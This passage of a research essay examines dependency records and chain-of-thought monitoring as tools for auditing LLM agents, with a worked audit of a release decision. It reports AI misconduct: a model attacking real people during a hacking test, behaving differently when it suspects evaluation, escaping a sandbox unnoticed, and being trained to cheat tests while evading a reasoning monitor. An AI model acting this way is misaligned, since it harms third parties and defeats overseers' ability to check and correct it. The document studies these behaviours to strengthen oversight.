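The researchers tested StateGraph on 50 cases they wrote themselves. In 17 of these, a crude system would withdraw too many claims, for instance when a claim has other support or a change is only temporary. StateGraph's rate of wrongly withdrawn claims was 5.2%, rising to 21.0% without the search for other support. This is the most direct evidence among these systems that other support matters in practice, but it is weak because the researchers ran no significance tests and no longer know how many runs each result combines.

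StateGraph's dependencies were also far from complete, with an F1 score of 61.7% against the annotated ones. The same language model proposes the dependencies, tests them and looks for other support, so it can repeat a misunderstanding at every stage.

The test for strict dependencies removes one premise at a time, which causes problems when a claim has two routes of support. If the model has both the audit report and the build evidence, f survives the loss of either, so the test classes every dependency of f as weak. If both routes later fail, f becomes "uncertain" under the paper's rules, and the agent may no longer assert it as a fact. But the code doesn't continue past a weak dependency, so a claim that rests on f, such as "customers should install this release", would remain current.

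### Storing the alternatives

The organizational memory that Miracle and colleagues propose avoids this problem because it stores each alternative justification as a separate set of premises, with AND joining the premises in a set and OR joining the sets. If the audit report is withdrawn, the code keeps f because the set {e, a} is still intact. If neither set is intact, the code retracts f and anything else left without support. An overseer can also read the sets in advance to see what would overturn f.

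To prevent circular support, the software searches a new premise's ancestors whenever somebody adds a justification, and rejects the addition if the claim being justified is among them. The design also has no OUT-lists, so a claim can't rest on the absence of a revocation notice. Somebody has to record evidence that no notice exists. With these restrictions, one pass through the affected claims determines which are supported, and the order in which the evidence arrived doesn't affect the result.

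When a retracted claim regains its support, Doyle's system automatically relabels it IN. The proposal instead returns it as "proposed", and a person must accept it before it regains full standing.

Alternative sets also carry a risk, because evidence that only partly supports a claim can be recorded as sufficient for it. When a model compares new evidence with existing claims and labels it as supporting one of them, the software adds a justification with that evidence as its only premise. Suppose the model labels d, "the auditor re-ran the tests", as supporting f. The software then treats d as sufficient, so f stays in the record even after the key and the audit report have both failed. Choudhary's flat lists of sources also kept unsupported summaries because they treated each entry as sufficient.

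In Grounded Continuation, the same judgement about d would make it a required premise, so f would be retracted too easily. The word "supports" covers both cases, so a model that maintains such a record has to decide whether new evidence is enough by itself, completes an existing set of premises or only adds confidence. Miracle and colleagues' main results measure how well their store retrieves relevant items, not how often a model would group the premises correctly.

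## Auditing with an imperfect graph

Any dependency record for a language model is likely to miss some premises and include others that made no difference. An overseer can still learn from the record by treating it as a set of predictions about how the agent would decide if its premises changed, and testing those predictions.

### An audit of the release decision

Suppose the release agent has approved an update that thousands of companies will install, and an overseer wants to know whether the approval was sound. In the record, f ("this release is safe to publish") follows from e and a (the build evidence) or from c (the audit report) alone. The audit takes six steps:

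1. Copy the prompt, documents, tool results and model version from the software's logs instead of relying on the agent's account.
2. List the assumptions behind the decision, including unstated ones such as "nobody tampered with the build machine".
3. Check the most important assumptions against outside evidence.
4. Write down what should happen, according to the graph, after the withdrawal of each assumption and of each combination that breaks every recorded route.
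5. Rerun the agent from just before the decision, several times with no change and several times with each withdrawal.
6. Compare the results with the predictions and investigate every mismatch.

The logs themselves need checking. Wang and colleagues surveyed agent tracing and found that few systems report any protection against altered traces.

For step 3, the overseer can rank each assumption by the chance that f has no support but would regain it if that assumption alone became true. With the earlier probabilities of 0.9 for the key (a), 0.8 for the build log (b) and 0.7 for the report (c), the ranking is:

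- c: 0.3 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.084
- b: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.054
- a: 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.024

The overseer would therefore contact the auditing firm first, then examine the log. The repeated tests, d, score 0 because the outcome never depends on them. An unrecorded assumption gets no score at all, however important it is.

Step 5 needs several runs because the agent's output varies. If ten reruns without the report all end in approval, the agent's refusal rate in such runs could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The overseer also has to remove copies of the withdrawn claim and anything the agent derived from it.

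| Withdrawn | Expected decision | Surprising decision | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | Approve, because e and a remain | Refuse | The build route lacks a premise, or the agent overlooked that route |
| c and a | Refuse | Approve | The agent has another route, or the recorded links are false |
| The release manager's reassuring message | Approve, because the record has no link from it | Refuse | The record lacks a dependency on the message |

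When the agent still approves without c and a, the overseer can rerun it with the audit report as its only document, and again with no documents. If it approves with the report and refuses with none, the link from c to f is real, and something else in the original context was also enough for approval. If the report makes no difference in any combination of documents, the link is false as a record of causal reliance. An agent that approves with no documents is either relying on its weights or approving everything.

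If the agent refuses after c is withdrawn, the refusal is harder to interpret, because the record may be right about logical support. Many of the small models that Park and colleagues tested abandoned answers that still had support. If e and a are enough, the release can stay published, but the overseer has learned that the agent handles retractions badly.

Results that match the predictions are weaker evidence, since the agent may simply have solved the problem afresh.

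### An audit of a real decision

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack real people outside the test. It submitted a malicious change to a software project, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. The model had stated that the people were simulated.

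Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested how far the attack depended on that premise. They took the summary of earlier work that the model would continue from, just before it submitted the malicious change, and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person and that the model was on the real internet. The model then ran for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. In separate runs, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

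After about four edits on average, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it still attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples, so the method could detect a change in behaviour.

Weakening the declared premise therefore changed the model's answers but not its actions. Either the attack never depended on the premise, or the model derived the premise again while working. Its arguments for the premise were often invalid. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI assistant that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human developers who use such assistants also keep such files.

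Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked even after edits that made them say, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between the models' answers and their actions was clear in only three. An auditor who only asks an agent what it would do without a premise may therefore get a misleading answer.

Reruns can also mislead if the model suspects it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognized the simulation too often. They also suspect that Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better than earlier Anthropic models partly because it thought someone might be testing its alignment. In Anthropic's audit of the newer Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts contained internal signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026)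 points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour.

### How errors accumulate

If the record includes each real dependency independently with probability r, a retraction that has to cross k links reaches the conclusion with probability r^k.

| r | 1 link | 5 links | 10 links | 20 links |
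|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

The probability that a retraction reaches a conclusion also depends on the shape of the graph. Suppose two separate five-link chains lead from c to a conclusion, and r is 0.95, so each chain is intact with probability 0.95⁵ = 0.77. If the conclusion needs both chains, the retraction reaches it when at least one is intact, which has probability 1 − (1 − 0.77)² = 0.95. If either chain is enough to support the conclusion, the retraction must cross both, which has probability 0.77² = 0.60.

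Real errors are rarely independent, because a model that misses one indirect remark will tend to miss others like it. If half the chains in a record have r = 1 and half have r = 0.9, the average is still 0.95, but a retraction crosses ten links in 67% of cases instead of 60%. All the failures are then in one half of the record, and the overseer can't tell from the average which half it is.

False dependencies accumulate in the same way and cause needless withdrawals. Suppose a conclusion rests on a chain of ten claims. None of them needs the audit report, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly listing it as a required premise. Withdrawing the report then removes the conclusion with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40. In a record with 1,000 such conclusions, an agent would have to re-verify about 400 unnecessarily.

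Mistakes in the reasoning itself need not accumulate like this. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, describe them with the approximation

error after step t + 1 = J × (error after step t) + new error,

where J is the factor by which a step enlarges or shrinks earlier errors. If J stays below 1, perhaps because later steps check earlier ones, old errors fade. The equation is a way of thinking about reasoning, not a measurement of any model. A gap in a dependency record has no such tendency to heal, because a retraction that stops at one claim can't resume further along the same chain.

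### Why one score is not enough

Edge precision is the share of recorded links that are real, and edge recall is the share of real links that the record contains. Retraction accuracy measures how often claims have the right standing after a withdrawal, and answer accuracy measures how often the agent's final answers are right. A system can do well on any of these measures and badly on another. For instance, the plain arrow diagram of the release example has perfect edge precision and recall but leads to wrong retractions.

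Edge recall also gives every link the same weight. If a record omits one of 100 links, its recall is 99% no matter which link is missing. A missing link at the end of a chain affects one conclusion, but a missing link between the signing key and a claim that supports 50 others could mean that all 50 are still accepted after the key fails.

Retraction accuracy can hide a failure too. If a withdrawal should remove 10 claims out of 1,000, a system that removes none of them still handles 99% of the claims correctly. Researchers should therefore report wrongly kept and wrongly removed claims separately.

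Answer accuracy depends on the model as well as the record. GPT-4o often failed on ReviseQA even when the record contained the right premises, and an agent that rechecks everything can answer well with a poor record. Researchers also need to state whether their reference links represent logical support, declared support or causal reliance. None of the benchmarks Wang and colleagues catalogued tests the complete chain of provenance.

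### What written reasoning discloses

From 2023 to 2025, researchers studied disclosure mainly by adding hints to questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews this work. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that a suggestion, such as an answer from a supposed expert, could sway a model whose chain of thought never mentioned it. Lanham and colleagues (2023) instead altered the chains of thought and found that the effect on answers varied by task. Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that when a hint influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

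*CRoS* (2026) uses a typical score. The experimenter adds a hint towards a wrong answer to questions that the model otherwise gets right. The score is the percentage of switches to the hinted answer in which the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. A model that switches 50 times and acknowledges the hint's influence in 20 of those cases scores 40%. The score doesn't penalize a model for crediting hints that had no effect.

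Young tested 12 open-weight models and found that the rate at which they acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time, and hints that invited agreement with the user 53.9% of the time. But three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between studies may come from the scoring.

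Research in 2026 has increasingly focused on monitorability instead. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well someone can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. On December 2, 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

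The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. A graph extracted from the model's written output would contain none of the intermediate steps in such a solution.

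AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but had trouble sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The test measures what models can do when instructed, so it doesn't show how often they leave things out in ordinary use.

In another test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Counting the 64% of runs in which it refused to try, it escaped unnoticed in about 16%. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

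In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated this lack of control as reassuring. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of internal coding tasks, so a model can become harder to check while its behaviour improves. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in a code.

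The decline is not uniform. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports Google DeepMind's assessment that Gemini 4 Argon has no more control over its chain of thought than Gemini 3.1 Pro, after accounting for text length.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found, in experiments on four Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 models, that monitoring can fail even when a model needs to write down its reasoning to reach the answer. Some researchers had hoped that reasoning would be easy to monitor in such cases.

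Davies and Bearman explain that a model's written reasoning can mislead in three ways, each of which needs its own test. The model may invent reasons after choosing an answer, which experimenters can reveal by giving it hints. It may need to produce text to compute, even though the words don't describe the computation, which experimenters can detect by altering the text. It may also hide information in its choice of words, in which case its performance should drop when someone paraphrases the reasoning. Passing one of these tests is little evidence about the others, and no leading developer reports all three.

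### Training models to write tidy graphs

Suppose a developer rewards agents for graphs in which every claim leads to the conclusion. A release agent that relied on the manager's message could earn the reward by adding links from the key, the log and the report to f. The reward depends only on the graph, so training can improve the graph without changing how the agent decides. The reward also discourages the agent from listing the message, because a grader would mark it down as a bad reason.

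The closest evidence concerns ordinary reasoning text. Young recounts that models that learned to exploit hints for reward through reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Davies and Bearman warn that penalizing particular content in a chain of thought can teach a model to hide its intentions instead of changing its behaviour. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes.

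Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such a model in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. The trained model often wrote programs that failed hidden tests, and the monitor caught only 1.4% of these cheats.

Even a reward unrelated to monitoring can make a model's reasoning somewhat harder to monitor. When Anwar and colleagues rewarded GPT-OSS-120B for shorter reasoning, its average score for complete and readable reasoning on GPQA Diamond fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

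Their remedy rewards reasoning that makes the model's output easier to predict. For each prompt x, the model writes n chains of thought z with outputs o. The reward for pair i is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ))],

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose the release agent writes two chains of thought, and a one-token approval has probability 0.9 after the first and 0.1 after the second. An approval that follows the first earns ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59. If approval is equally likely after both, the reward is zero, however tidy the reasoning looks. A second term penalizes changes in which outputs follow a given chain of thought, so that the model can't cheaply invent a private code.

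With both terms, the monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheats and raised false alarms on 3.9% of honest solutions. Without the second term, it caught 54.5%, but false alarms rose to 20.1%. Rewarding longer reasoning alone raised the share caught to only 3.9%. Declared reasoning can therefore become more informative without training against a particular monitor, although the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheats with both terms.

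This reward alone would not produce a justification graph, because a chain of thought consisting only of "I will approve this release" predicts the decision perfectly without giving any premises. A reward for graphs would have to test whether each step depends on its listed premises. When Liu and colleagues trained models in roughly this way, the added term had almost no measurable effect.

### Partial graphs and false assurance

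*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends investing in monitoring even though it misses some misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that most practical oversight doesn't require reasoning that matches everything the model did, as long as a monitor can identify what matters, such as whether an action will cause harm. A partial graph can meet this standard. If it links the approval to a forged report, the overseer can investigate that link even when other parts of the graph are missing. Incomplete records also helped Tether avoid many unsafe publications.

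Models don't omit influences at random, which weakens this argument. The models Young tested were poor at acknowledging the kind of hint that most resembles the manager's message. A reviewer who follows the graph may therefore spend time on the documents and never look at the message.

A clean record is stronger evidence of a proper approval when the agent discloses improper influences more often. Suppose one approval in five rests on an improper influence, and the agent never reports one falsely. At the lowest disclosure rate in Young's study, 39.7%, finding none in the record lowers the probability of an improper influence from 20% to 13%. At the highest, 89.9%, the probability falls to 2.5%. An overseer who doesn't know the agent's disclosure rate for this kind of decision can't tell which figure applies.

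A tidy graph can make a bad decision look well founded. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's conclusion that its monitor would probably have missed similar behaviour by Mythos 5 in another incident, because the model's invalid reasoning would have justified its actions. A graph of the attack in AISI's test might run neatly from "the maintainer is simulated" to "the attack is in scope". Past successes also don't prove that such graphs are safe to trust. OpenAI noted in a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

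But an overseer could use the same graph to find which premise to check, and evidence from outside the model could show that the maintainer was real. An overseer can use the graph to look for problems and require independent evidence for the important premises before approving anything. The danger is in treating a complete-looking graph as permission to proceed. The overseer could also plant known influences, such as a fake message from a manager, and measure how many are missing from the record.

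All this takes human time and understanding. Birardi and Paulo estimate that reading one attribution graph takes two hours, which rules out routine checks by hand. Written reasoning can also be hard to follow. Davies and Bearman describe how an OpenAI report on misaligned agents printed plain-language interpretations beside excerpts from the agents' reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals. They suggest that developers publish a readability score from 0 to 4, given by a language model that researchers have calibrated against human ratings. The monitors in the AISI sandbox test and in Anwar and colleagues' experiments were programs, so their detection rates don't show how much a human reviewer would catch.
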